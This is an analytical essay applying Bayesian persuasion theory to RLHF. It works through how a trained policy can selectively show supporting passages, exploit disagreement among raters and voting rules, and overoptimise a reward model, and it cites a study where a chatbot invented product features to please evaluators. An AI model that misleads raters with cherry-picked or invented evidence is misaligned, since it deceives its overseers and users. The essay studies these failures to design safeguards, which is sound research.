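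In their paper on heterogeneous priors, Alonso and Câmara note that rational people can keep disagreeing when they have no records or experiments to settle the matter. Their model assumes that people know they disagree, that nobody rules out any state, and that everyone agrees on how likely each message is in each state. Raters can therefore disagree about how often the AI is right but must agree on how it selects its passages.

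A developer who has several ratings of one answer can keep the majority's label or take the average. If each answer goes to one rater picked at random, a reward model fitted to the labels estimates the share of the pool that would approve, which amounts to averaging. WebGPT's developers instead fitted their reward model to raters' choices between two answers.

### Three raters and one policy

Suppose that 30 percent of answers are correct and that three raters have priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each approves when her posterior is at least 0.5, and all three see the same passages and know the policy's selection rule. As before, the policy shows support with every correct answer and with some share *b* of the wrong ones. A rater with prior μ approves a supported answer if

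*b* ≤ μ/(1 − μ),

which gives limits of 1/4, 3/7 and 1 for the three raters. Each row of the table shows the result of one choice of *b*.

| Wrong answers supported | Who approves a supported answer | Majority approves, of 100 | All three approve, of 100 | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | The 0.5 rater | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 3/7 | The 0.3 and 0.5 raters | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| 1/4 | All three | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5% |
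| None | All three | 30 | 30 | 30% |

Under majority rule, the policy does best by persuading the middle rater. It wins approval for 60 percent of answers, including 43 percent of the wrong ones. After seeing support, the three raters believe the answer is correct with probabilities 0.37, 0.50 and 0.70, so the other two always outvote the sceptic. If the developer requires unanimity, the policy has to persuade the sceptic too, and it wins approval for 47.5 percent of answers, including 25 percent of the wrong ones.

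A policy that maximises average approval also targets the sceptic. To get her approval, it must stop supporting 12.5 wrong answers in every 100 answers, but each answer it still supports now earns three approvals instead of two. Average approval rises from 40 to 47.5 percent. No mixture of these options does better, because the highest line on the graph of average approval runs from a belief of 0 to the belief that just satisfies the sceptic.

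When raters choose between pairs of answers, the sceptic's higher standard may not affect her choices. If a rater would trust two answers equally without evidence, her general trust in the AI affects both alike, so her preference depends only on the passages. All three raters would then choose a supported answer over an unsupported one, as long as support is even slightly more common among correct answers. We therefore can't tell from their choices how strong the support must be before each of them would approve.

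Raters' views about the subject do not cancel out in this way. If 70 percent of raters prefer one answer because it fits what they already believe, a reward model like WebGPT's scores it about 0.85 points above the other. Best-of-*n* sampling between the two then always picks it, so the other 30 percent of raters have no influence on the choice.

### How disagreement creates room for persuasion

Alonso and Câmara model open disagreement between a sender and a single receiver who have different priors. They show that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to shift beliefs, because the set of possible signal structures stays the same. But it does change how valuable each structure is to the sender, since the two can agree on how a study works and still disagree about how often it will produce each result.

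In the example, the politician gave the encouraging result a 90 percent probability and the bureaucrat gave it only 60 percent. Alonso and Câmara show more generally that if the sender values each further increase in the receiver's action no more than the last, the sender gains from a study only if it can produce a favourable result that the receiver considers less likely than the sender does. In the best study for the sender, the gap between their probabilities is wider for more favourable results.

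If a lobbyist and a politician start from different priors, a partly revealing study is often best for the lobbyist. "Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors" suggests that this could explain slanted industry-funded research, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example could not.

Training averages the policy's score over real answers, so the true share of correct answers plays the role of the sender's prior, even if the policy holds no prior itself. When answers are either right or wrong, the policy may gain very little from disagreement among raters. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and three raters start with priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 that an answer is correct. Each rater reports their updated belief as a score, and the policy earns the average. It earns 0.300 whether it shows nothing or reveals everything. It can earn 0.302 by proving about 18 answers in 100 correct and leaving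 the rest indistinguishable. Compared with showing nothing, this raises the most sceptical rater's average score, because that rater underestimates how often proof will appear, and the rise is slightly larger than the fall in the most trusting rater's score.

If the most trusting rater's prior is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the policy does best by revealing nothing, which gives it 0.333. A spread of priors can therefore reduce disclosure when it leans towards trust. Alonso and Câmara also give a two-state case where the sender cannot gain from providing evidence, whatever the two priors are, because evidence raises the receiver's action exactly when the sender wants it lower.

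### When a majority loses from the evidence

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a group of voters to approve a proposal and designs a public test of it. The voters share one prior but differ in what they gain or lose. With two states, the results also cover raters with different priors, because a different prior has the same effect as a different threshold. In the running example, the three raters' thresholds become 0.63, 0.50 and 0.30.

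If approval takes *k* votes, fewer than the whole group, at most *k* − 1 voters gain from the politician's test. If *k* voters gained, the politician could weaken the evidence slightly, keep all their votes and win approval more often. Under simple majority rule, a majority of voters therefore do no better than if they had decided on their priors alone. Under unanimity nobody loses, since each voter can block the proposal.

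The three raters fit this result. Suppose each gains 1 when the group approves a correct answer and loses 1 when it approves a wrong one. Without evidence, the majority would reject everything. With the evidence that wins a majority, and judging by their own priors, the trusting rater expects to gain 28.6 per 100 answers, the middle rater to break even, and the sceptic to lose 14.3.

A majority loses when the sender wins over different groups with different messages. In Alonso and Câmara's simplest example, there are three voters and three equally likely states. Each voter gains 1.1 from the proposal in one state and loses 1 in the other two, and each state favours a different voter. The sender, a politician, runs a test that rules out one of the two false states. The two voters who could still benefit each expect to gain 0.05, so they approve. This happens after every result, so the proposal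 always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. If the voters had known the true state, two of the three would have voted no.

That example relies on voters who want different things. A second example shows that the problem can arise even among voters who would all make the same decision if they knew the truth. In an invented version with raters, 30 of 100 answers are correct, 50 contain a minor error and 20 contain a serious one. The table shows each rater's gain or loss when the group approves an answer of each kind.

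| Rater | Correct answer | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| B | +1 | −0.25 | −4 |
| C | +1 | −0.25 | −1 |

All three raters would approve only correct answers if they could identify them, and would reject everything without evidence. But compared with B, A minds minor errors much more and serious errors much less. The policy can use one kind of passage for 12.5 correct answers and all 50 answers with minor errors, and B and C will approve these answers. It can use another kind for the other 17.5 correct answers and 14 answers with serious errors, and A and C will approve those.

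A majority now approves 94 answers in 100. C gains 3.5, but A loses 37.5 and B loses 38.5. Each of them voted correctly given what they knew. Their losses come from the answers that the other two approved.

Requiring unanimity stops the policy from playing the two groups off against each other. Its best option is then to support the 30 correct answers and 30 with minor errors. A breaks even, while B and C each gain 22.5. Alonso and Câmara prove that when voters rank the states in the same order and would agree if they knew the truth, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any other voting rule. If voters rank the states in the same order but may disagree even when they know the truth, a majority still does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority, provided a majority would have rejected the proposal without evidence.

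These voters care about what the group decides, but a rater who is paid for her own verdicts may not. If she doesn't, the developer and the people who later use the AI bear the loss.

### One message for everyone or one for each rater

So far every rater has seen the same passages. A sender who can send each receiver a different message has more power. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) gives the example of a prosecutor who could speak to each juror privately, which American courts forbid. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who commits to a rule for sending private messages to get a group to adopt a product. In their basic model, each receiver's payoff depends only on her own choice and the state of the world, as it does for raters paid for their own accuracy.

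The next table gives the highest approval a policy can win from the original three raters with each kind of message.

| How ratings are combined | Same passages for all | Different passages for each |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 47.5% | 69.2% |
| Majority | 60 in 100 | 77.5 in 100 |
| Unanimity | 47.5 in 100 | 47.5 in 100 |

With separate messages, the policy can persuade each rater as if she were the only one. If it maximizes average approval, the three raters approve 47.5, 60 and 100 of every 100 answers. If it maximizes majority approval, it needs to persuade only one of the two stricter raters on each answer, because the trusting rater approves everything. It shows the sceptic supporting evidence for 17.5 wrong answers and the middle rater supporting evidence for a different 30. A majority then approves 68 percent of wrong answers, up from 43 percent.

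This can happen even when the raters share the same prior. If all three had a prior of 0.3, the policy could still get majority approval for 75 answers in 100 by spreading its supporting evidence among the raters so that exactly two approve each of 45 wrong answers.

If approval must be unanimous, the policy needs every rater to approve the same answers, so sending them separate messages doesn't help. Arieli and Babichenko find that a sender should make positive recommendations coincide as much as possible when the value of adding an adopter grows with the number who have already adopted. Similarly, Kerman and Tenev (2024) find that when voters follow their own beliefs, public communication is best for the sender exactly when some voter has a veto.

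Private persuasion works less well on voters who think about when their vote matters. In the majority example, the sceptic's vote changes the result only if the middle rater has rejected the answer. The middle rater rejects only wrong answers, so a sceptic who cares about the group's decision should vote no even when she sees support. In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) show more generally that when voters are identical, the private messages that work best on sincere voters make sincere voting a mistake for all of them. Raters who work alone and are paid for their own verdicts have little reason to think about when their vote matters.

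*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows that the sender's advantage from using private rather than public messages can keep growing as the problem gets larger. Private messages are also easier to optimise in many cases. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method for choosing public messages is guaranteed to get within any fixed fraction of the best result.

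A single policy scored by a shared reward model is much closer to the public case. It writes one response to each question without information about who will rate it, and the reward model's score doesn't depend on the rater. The policy could move towards private messages if the question revealed something about the rater. For example, if medical questions always went to doctors, the policy could learn which passages doctors accept and use different ones for other questions. An AI with a stored record of a user's opinions could tailor its messages more precisely after training, although it would need an incentive to do so.

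Pooling raters in the public model also resembles having one person judge a long answer. Yachbes and Tardos point out that their reader, who guesses many yes-or-no facts from one message, can be seen as a group of receivers who each judge one fact. In both cases, a message that wins the policy one approval may lose it another.

### Does a diverse pool protect against selected evidence?

Mixing trusting and sceptical raters does not always force the policy to offer better evidence. The table gives the number of wrong answers that the best policy supports for several pools of three raters, still with 30 correct answers in 100 and the same passages shown to everyone.

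| Priors in the pool | Under majority rule, of 70 | Under average approval, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Under majority rule, a sceptic who is outvoted does not protect the panel. Her prior could fall from 0.2 to 0.02 without changing what the policy does. If a second rater is also sceptical, the outcome changes because the rater with the middle prior is then a sceptic.

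With average approval, one moderate sceptic is enough to cut the number of supported wrong answers from 30 to 17.5. But if she is more sceptical, with a prior below 0.125, satisfying her requires the policy to give up so many other approvals that it does better by ignoring her. It then returns to the evidence that satisfies the middle rater, and the number of supported wrong answers returns to 30.

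The share of sceptical raters also matters. Suppose the sceptics have a prior of 0.2 and the other raters have a prior of 0.3. Average approval is 47.5 percent if the policy satisfies everyone, while ignoring the sceptics gets 60 percent approval from the others and none from the sceptics. The policy therefore ignores the sceptics if they make up less than about 21 percent of the pool. With two sceptics among ten raters, it supports 30 wrong answers per 100 answers, and with three it supports 17.5.

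In the last row, most of the pool overrates the policy, and adding one sceptic doesn't help under either rule. Diverse priors protect the pool only if enough raters have low ones. If the raters' errors tend in the same direction, a larger pool will reproduce them.

The makeup of the pool may also be uncertain. Kosterina studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the least favourable one. An example is a drug company that knows only a lower bound on the regulator's confidence. A policy optimised for the least favourable prior among the three raters would satisfy the sceptic and support only 17.5 wrong answers. But training rewards average performance, so it doesn't push a policy to satisfy a rare sceptic in the same way.

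Requiring unanimity guarantees that the sceptic's judgment counts, but it can also let a single rater block every answer, so that the training score no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In the earlier example where even the most thorough search left a 10 percent doubt, no passage could persuade a rater whose prior was below about 0.045.

All these figures assume that raters become less willing to approve as the policy supports more wrong answers. A fixed reward model doesn't adjust like this, but the sceptic's ratings can still influence it. Suppose all three raters approved past answers with strong passages, while only the two more trusting ones approved those with weak passages. A reward model fitted to average approval gives strong passages a score of 1 and weak ones about 0.67. The policy then uses a strong passage whenever it can find one, which favours correct answers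 if strong passages are more common for them. A reward model fitted to majority labels gives both kinds a score of 1, so the policy gains nothing by using a strong passage instead of a weak one. Even with averaging, a weak passage scores higher than none, so the policy will still add one to a wrong answer when it can't find a stronger one.

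## Do raters learn over repeated rounds of training?

Developers often train a policy in rounds, collecting fresh ratings and fitting a new reward model each time. Over many rounds, raters could build up a record of how the policy selects its passages, but that record is of little use unless somebody finds out which approved answers were wrong. The policy could also gain a reputation that it would lose by misleading raters. This protects raters only if the policy will give up an approval now to keep later ones, which ordinary training does not reward.

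### Retraining on correct labels

Under the policy that shows three supporting passages out of 20, the three together should multiply the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.04. Raters with selection neglect double the odds for each passage, so they give a supported answer a 0.77 probability of being right and approve it. If an expert then labels the answers correctly, the raters learn that only 31 percent of the answers they approved were right. They start rejecting answers with three supporting passages, including the right ones.

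What the policy learns next depends on how raters treat unlabelled evidence. Suppose they correct the weight they give to three passages but still let each further passage double the odds. Suppose also that the policy shows the fewest passages that will win approval, whenever it has found that many. A fourth passage would raise the raters' belief only to 0.47, which is too low for approval, so the policy moves to five. After new labels lead raters to correct the weight they give to five passages, the policy moves to six, and then to seven in the same way.

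| Round | Supporting passages shown | Raters' belief | True share correct | Wrong answers approved, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 53.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 27.4 |

After the fourth round, the labels show that slightly more than half of the supported answers are right, so the raters keep approving them and the process stops. The raters now get 72 of 100 verdicts right, up from 32. The policy gets 57 approvals, close to the 60 it could get with commitment. It can keep the raters' trust without commitment because only 39 percent of wrong answers have seven supporting passages, just under the limit of 3/7 (about 43 percent).

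The outcome is worse if the screen has room for only three passages. The policy can then win approval only by changing the kind of passage, perhaps to longer extracts or ones from more famous journals, and raters may trust each new kind too much for a round before the labels correct them. A committed sender would restore the value of its evidence by withholding it from some wrong answers, but a policy trained on one answer at a time won't.

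In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a loop of this kind for four rounds with small language models. In each round they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again. A much larger reward model stood in for the human labellers. Overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits quirks of its reward model without giving better answers, tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains faded after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. The larger model's preferences defined what counted as a good answer, so no response could lead to a wrong label. The experiment therefore shows what retraining achieves in the favourable case where the labels are right.

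### Finding out which approved answers were wrong

Frequent expert labels expose a large distortion quickly. If an expert checks ten approved answers in the first round and finds three right, that result is about 160 times more likely if the true share of right answers is 0.31 than if it is 0.77, as the raters believe. In the third round, the raters believe the share is 0.53 and it is actually 0.42, so evidence of the same strength would take more than 200 labels. A developer with a small budget for experts will tend to remove the largest distortions and leave the moderate ones.

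The labels also have to cover answers that raters approved. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) studies a long-lived sender facing a series of short-lived receivers, and distinguishes actions that reveal the outcome from actions that don't. If the action the sender wants leaves the outcome hidden, receivers never abandon the signal structure that is best for the sender. A developer would create this situation by sending only rejected or disputed answers to experts, because nobody would then check the approved ones.

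Outcomes may also become known on their own, but late. If the labels in the example came one round later, raters would approve the three-passage answers for two rounds instead of one. By the time they corrected the weight, the new weight might fit a policy the AI no longer used.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether evaluators could see simulated outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. They trained chatbots to advise customers who had to choose among three products and couldn't see all the features. The customer's utility was −1 for a purchase that failed their requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. When evaluators rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K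 resolution when none of the three did. When evaluators first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. A language model played the customers and evaluators during training, and the results of a separate study with human users also favoured the method.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. As long as it doesn't take the chatbot's advice as input, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making the advice sound better. This independence is easier to achieve in shopping than in question answering. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to simulate the consequences of trusting a cited answer, it would need to determine whether the answer is right, which is what the rater was supposed to judge. The chatbot also invented features, so the experiment tests false claims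 as well as selective ones.

Raters who never learn any outcomes can still learn from how often support appears. Three random passages would all support the answer in about 8 cases in 100, and in only 22 in 100 even if every answer were right. The raters see three supporting passages in more than 97 cases in 100, so they can infer that somebody selected the passages. They can also work out how far to trust a supported answer. If a share *f* of answers comes with support, a supported answer is right with probability at most μ/*f*, because the supported right answers can't outnumber all the right answers. With μ = 0.3 and *f* = 0.975, the limit is 0.31, so a rater could reach the correct verdict without ever being told whether an approved answer was right.

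But she would need to know μ, how often the current policy is right, and estimating that takes some correct labels. People may also miss the clue, as participants did in the urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues.

### A sender with a record to protect

Economists have asked whether a sender without commitment might behave as if he had it because he must persuade people again later. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, describe an online seller who knows the quality of each item and chooses whether to recommend it to one new customer at a time. Later customers read the reviews. A third of the items are good, and a customer buys when she thinks an item is at least as likely to be good as bad. With commitment, the seller would recommend all the good items and half of the bad ones, and two thirds of his items would sell. Without commitment, and with a complete and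 accurate public record, his average payoff is at most one third, which he could get by always being honest.

This is because the recommender will hold back the bad items he is supposed not to recommend only if recommending a bad item gains him nothing. Whenever reviews expose a bad recommendation, customers must therefore ignore him for long enough to cancel his gain. He then profits only from the good items. In the running example, the same argument lowers the policy's maximum from 60 approvals to 30. If the reviews are right only 90 percent of the time, customers sometimes punish him for recommending a good item, and the maximum falls to about 27.

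Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the payoff from commitment if and only if feedback is perfect and the best committed rule never randomises. The rule that supports 3/7 of wrong answers does randomise, so it fails the second condition. Best and Quigley suggest a workaround they call a coin and cup. The seller tosses a coin under a cup, looks at it before he speaks, and recommends a bad item only if the coin shows heads. After the sale, the customer lifts the cup and records the coin with her review. She faces the same odds as under the randomising rule, but everyone can check afterwards that the seller followed it. A log of the policy's searches could allow a similar check if the policy's rule were to show support whenever it found at least seven supporting passages.

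A coarse record can sometimes work better than a complete one. Best and Quigley also propose an aggregator that publishes only a rating of "good" or "bad". It tests the seller after a long run of sales, and if he has too many bad reviews, customers see a "bad" rating and ignore him for a fixed time. They can't see individual reviews or the date of the next test. Because a long test averages out mistaken reviews, the seller is rarely punished while he follows the required rule. In the published version (2024), Best and Quigley conclude that coarse statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without loss.

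The aggregator can help or hurt raters, depending on its pass mark. It can hold a seller to near-complete honesty even when reviews are noisy, or it can let him mislead customers as often as a committed sender would. As a real example, Best and Quigley cite research on a 2002 rule that made American brokers disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent, and prices then responded more strongly to them.

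A sender can also build a reputation when the receiver is unsure what type of sender he is. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the sender either always follows a fixed rule or is strategic and free to lie. The truth and the message become public after every period, so a strategic sender can gain trust by imitating the fixed rule. If he is very patient and that rule is close to the best one he could commit to, he does nearly as well as he would with commitment.

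Suppose a rater is 90 percent sure that she faces a disciplined policy, which supports every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, rather than an opportunistic one. Even if the opportunistic policy supports everything, she expects support for only 28 percent of wrong answers. She therefore gives a supported answer a 60 percent chance of being right and approves it, so an opportunistic policy could support every wrong answer and still be believed. But if she discovers that one supported answer was wrong, her confidence that the policy is disciplined falls to 64 percent. Below about 71 percent, she would reject supported answers if she expected the opportunistic policy to support everything, so that policy would have to start withholding support from some wrong answers.

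Mathevet and colleagues find that, in equilibrium, a sender with a very high reputation lies with certainty and receivers still trust him. When his reputation is lower, he sometimes tells the truth to rebuild it. In their computations, a better reputation nearly always goes with more lying. They also note that the sender eventually loses his reputation for being trustworthy. An AI's good record is therefore not a reason for a rater to stop checking its evidence.

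### Raters who learn by trial and error

A rater might also learn which passages to trust without forming any theory of the policy. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) model a receiver who uses past results to decide how to respond to each message. The sender makes no commitment and can choose his signals after seeing how she plans to respond. Lin and Chen measure her learning by her regret, or how much more she would have earned by using the best fixed response to each message throughout. A learning method has "no regret" if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

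When the rater can only approve or reject, the persuasion limit holds again if she learns to do about as well as she would by rejecting everything. To do that, she must approve at least roughly as many right answers as wrong ones. Only 30 answers in 100 are right, so she can approve at most about 60. This holds even if she doesn't know the selection rule or the prior, and even if the policy doesn't commit to a rule.

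For example, suppose the policy supports only right answers for the first 1,000 questions and then supports every answer. The rater approves supported answers as long as at least half of those she has seen so far were right. She approves the 300 right answers in the first phase and the next 750 answers in the second, which makes 1,050 approvals in 1,750 answers, or 60 percent. This rate is no higher than the policy would get from ordinary persuasion, but all 525 of the wrong answers she approves come in the second phase.

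When the receiver has three actions, a sender can do better than with commitment. Lin and Chen construct a case in which he is honest for the first half of the game and then swaps the meanings of his two messages. The receiver favours whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, so her early results still affect her choices after the swap. For one message, she keeps her old response almost to the end. For the other, she soon drops it, but the action that would now suit her best still has a poor record, so she settles on the third action, which benefits the sender. He averages about 0.5 per round, when a committed sender facing an ideal receiver would get 0. The receiver can protect herself by checking whether she would have done better to replace one particular action with another each time she took it. If her average regret on this test shrinks to zero, the sender can't do noticeably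 better than with commitment, even if he knows her learning method. A rating form with an "unsure" option gives the rater a third action, so it would call for this stricter kind of learning.

The protection assumes that the receiver has no private information. Lin and Chen cite related games in which a sender can exploit even this kind of learner if the learner has some. A rater's specialist knowledge may count as private information. The receiver also needs feedback on her payoffs, which for a rater means finding out how her approvals turned out. She learns about each message separately, so under Lin and Chen's general bound, she needs 100 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee if the policy uses 100 times as many kinds of passage.

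### A policy that learns about its raters

The policy learns too, from the rater's approvals. *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's payoffs. In each round he announces a signal structure, and a receiver of unknown type responds optimally to it. Afterwards he learns her type in one version of the model and only her action in the other. In both versions, his average shortfall from the best single structure in hindsight shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

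If the sender learns the receiver's type, his shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. If he sees only her action, the shortfall under Castiglioni and colleagues' method falls in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/5), and the same cut takes 100,000 times as many. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) achieves the 1/√*T* rate in the second case too. In the prosecutor's example, Castiglioni and colleagues show that the sender has only two structures to try, full disclosure and the one that wins 60 convictions in 100. But with many states and types of receiver, they prove that no efficient method is likely to exist.

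*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) later dropped the assumption that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver has information that the sender can't see, and the sender must learn how good that information is from the receiver's decisions.

A sender can therefore find the best persuasion policy from approvals alone. But Castiglioni and colleagues assume that the receiver learns of every new signal structure before she responds to it. In RLHF, the reward model is fixed between rounds of ratings and doesn't adjust when the policy changes, so the policy can settle on evidence that would never persuade a rater who knew how it was chosen.

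### Whose memory counts?

An individual rater may judge a few hundred answers and leave. What she learned about the policy then remains only in her ratings and in the reward model that developers fit to them. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of retaining this information, fitting each new reward model to the latest round of preferences alone, to all the rounds together, or to a sample from each round that kept the total amount of data constant. Using all the rounds gave by far the best results.

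The retraining example suggests why. A reward model fitted only to the fourth round would have little evidence that three passages are worthless, so the policy could return to showing three. But combining the rounds also gives the reward model more data, which may explain part of the improvement. Keeping some old data wasn't enough, since one of the worst combinations sampled equally from all rounds. That combination also started each new policy from the previous one, and Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried forward in this way often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Starting again from the original model was safer, as a policy carried forward can keep behaviour that worked on earlier raters long after the raters have changed their minds.

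Keeping old ratings is also risky if they were wrong. In the first round of the example, raters approved 67 or 68 wrong answers. If developers add new ratings without correcting those approvals, the reward model will learn partly from raters who did not yet understand the AI's selection of evidence. The experiment didn't test this risk because its simulated labellers never made such mistakes.

Memory alone doesn't give the policy a reason to protect its reputation. Suppose that raters would respond to one exposed error by rejecting everything from then on. By supporting a wrong answer, the policy gains one approval now and loses the 0.3 approvals that it could expect from honesty on each later answer. If it values each later answer δ times as much as the one before, honesty pays only when

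0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

that is, when δ is at least about 0.77. Mathevet and colleagues assume the same minimum level of patience. Training that scores each answer separately sets δ to 0. The score for today's answer includes nothing for the trust that raters will place in tomorrow's, so the policy has no reason to protect that trust. It equally has no reason to build trust in order to exploit it later, although the same thing can happen by accident if raters come to trust an early version and training then changes it.

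Raters can't easily bargain with such a policy either. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that a receiver in a long relationship might stop cooperating for a while to push the sender to be more honest. A rater facing the policy that wins 60 approvals would lose nothing by doing this, since she gets 70 verdicts right either way. A human sender who lost every approval might give in. But if raters reject everything, all messages get the same score, so training can't favor the evidence that would have satisfied them. Raters would have to keep approving some answers so that better evidence still scored higher.

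Users who discover errors may stop paying for the system, so the developer has a reason to pay for expert labels and correct old ratings. Training will change the policy to reflect this risk only if the developer builds it into the scores.

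## Can approval rules or a second sender reduce the distortion?

A developer can choose what the policy is rewarded for, whereas a judge can't choose what the prosecutor wants. The forum reply mentioned earlier therefore proposed penalising an AI for withholding information. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often raters notice an omission. Developers could also commit in advance to a stricter approval rule, or add a second AI that gains by exposing the first.

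### Penalising the policy for withholding

Suppose the policy gains 1 from an approval. If it hides a contrary passage, raters notice with probability *d*, and it then loses *F* instead. Hiding the passage has no expected gain once *F* reaches (1 − *d*)/*d*. This threshold is 9 if raters notice one case in ten, and no penalty is large enough if they never notice.

Raters will also accuse some honest answers, with probability *e*. Giving an honest answer is still worthwhile if *F* is at most (1 − *e*)/*e*, so a suitable penalty exists whenever *d* is greater than *e*. With *d* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.05, any penalty between 9 and 19 works. Requiring *d* to be greater than *e* is fairly mild, but *d* is an average over different kinds of omission. If raters notice some kinds and miss others, training will push the policy towards the kinds they miss.

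The developer also has to define withholding, because a policy that shows three of 20 passages omits the other 17. Penalising every omission would leave the rater with all 20 to read. A program could compare the answer with the search log and penalise only missing contrary passages, but it would have to recognise which passages are contrary. A policy that writes its own queries can also avoid finding them.

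Another option is to reward the sender for the rater's confidence in either verdict. A committed sender then does best by revealing everything to an informed rater. If the rater neglects selection, the same reward can encourage the sender to mislead her. In the 20-passage example, three supporting passages move her belief to 0.77, while three unsupportive ones move it to 0.07, which is further from 0.5. The policy can find three unsupportive passages for more than 99 percent of answers, right or wrong, so it would get the most reward by leading her to reject nearly all of them.

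### When the rater commits first

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, reverse the order of commitment by having the listener first fix a rule for what will persuade her. A speaker who wants her to accept regardless of the truth then makes claims about several aspects of the case, and she can check only one. For example, an employer may have time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

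Suppose there are two aspects, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if the values add up to at least 1. If she ignores the speaker and checks the first aspect, she does best to accept when it is at least 1/2, and she makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases. If she lets the speaker choose which aspect to prove but keeps the same bar, he shows her the higher value and she still makes 25 mistakes. If she raises the bar to 2/3, she makes only about 17. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

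The higher bar allows for the speaker's selection in advance, so the listener doesn't have to work out its effect in each case.

Another of their examples has three aspects, which we can read as three claims in an answer. Each claim is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. The answer deserves approval if at least two claims are true, and the rater has time to check only one. The answer deserves approval in four of the eight equally likely combinations.

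| Rule for approval | Good combinations approved, of 4 | Bad combinations approved, of 4 | Mistakes, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy proves any one claim it likes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The rater always checks the first claim | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The policy names two claims as true, and the rater checks one of them at random | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the last rule, if an answer has only one true claim, the AI has to name a false one as well, so the answer passes half the time. An answer with no true claims never passes.

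Glazer and Rubinstein show that this rule is the best available by comparing a good case with two bad ones that each differ from it in a single claim. In one comparison, only the first two claims are true in the good case, while only the first or only the second is true in the bad cases. If the rater accepts the good case after checking the first claim, the bad case where that claim is true would pass the same check. If she accepts after checking the second, the other bad case would pass. She can avoid both errors only by rejecting the good case, so the chances of a mistake in the three cases add up to at least 1. Combining the three comparisons of this kind shows that no rule can make fewer than 1.5 mistakes in total.

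Random checks are especially useful when one fact is uninformative by itself. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a lawyer who tells a judge that two testimonies contradict each other, when the judge can investigate only one. If each testimony could take ten forms, there are 100 combinations. Under the best rule without randomness, the judge makes nine mistakes. If the judge instead asks the lawyer what both testimonies contain and then checks one at random, the average falls to five. A rater could use the same method to test an AI's claim that two studies have conflicting results.

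With two aspects, the best rule makes mistakes in at most a third of cases, but this guarantee is weak when most answers are wrong. Rejecting everything wrongly rejects the good answers, which are a share μ of the total, and random checking wrongly accepts at most half of the rest, so the smaller of the two error rates is at most 1/3. In the running example, rejecting everything makes 30 mistakes per 100 answers and random checking makes at most 35, so the guarantee is no better than rejecting everything, although a particular problem may allow a better rule.

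A rater might want to abandon her rule after hearing the policy's claims. For two aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that an optimal rule can be credible, meaning that the speaker has a best response to it that gives the listener no reason to depart from the rule. The rule in the three-claim example is also credible. Suppose that when only one claim is true, the policy pairs it with a false one chosen at random. A rater who confirms the claim she checks should then give the answer an 8/11 chance of being good, so she would want to approve it even without the rule.

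### An approval rule for passages

Training on approval fits models in which the listener commits in advance better than models in which the sender does. A fixed reward model is in effect a listener's commitment to a rule for what will persuade her. But developers usually fit the reward model to raters' past reactions, which don't account for how the policy will respond.

In the 20-passage example, a developer could instead require the policy to name 12 passages as supporting the answer. A program would draw three of the 12 at random, and the rater would approve only if all three supported the answer. A policy with fewer than 12 supporting passages would have to list some that don't support the answer, and the program might draw one of them.

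| What the rater reads | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Right verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages chosen by the policy, which she takes for a random sample | almost 100% | 96% | 32 |
| Three passages drawn at random from all 20 | 22% | 3% | 75 |
| Three passages drawn at random from 12 that the policy names | 82% | 14% | 85 |

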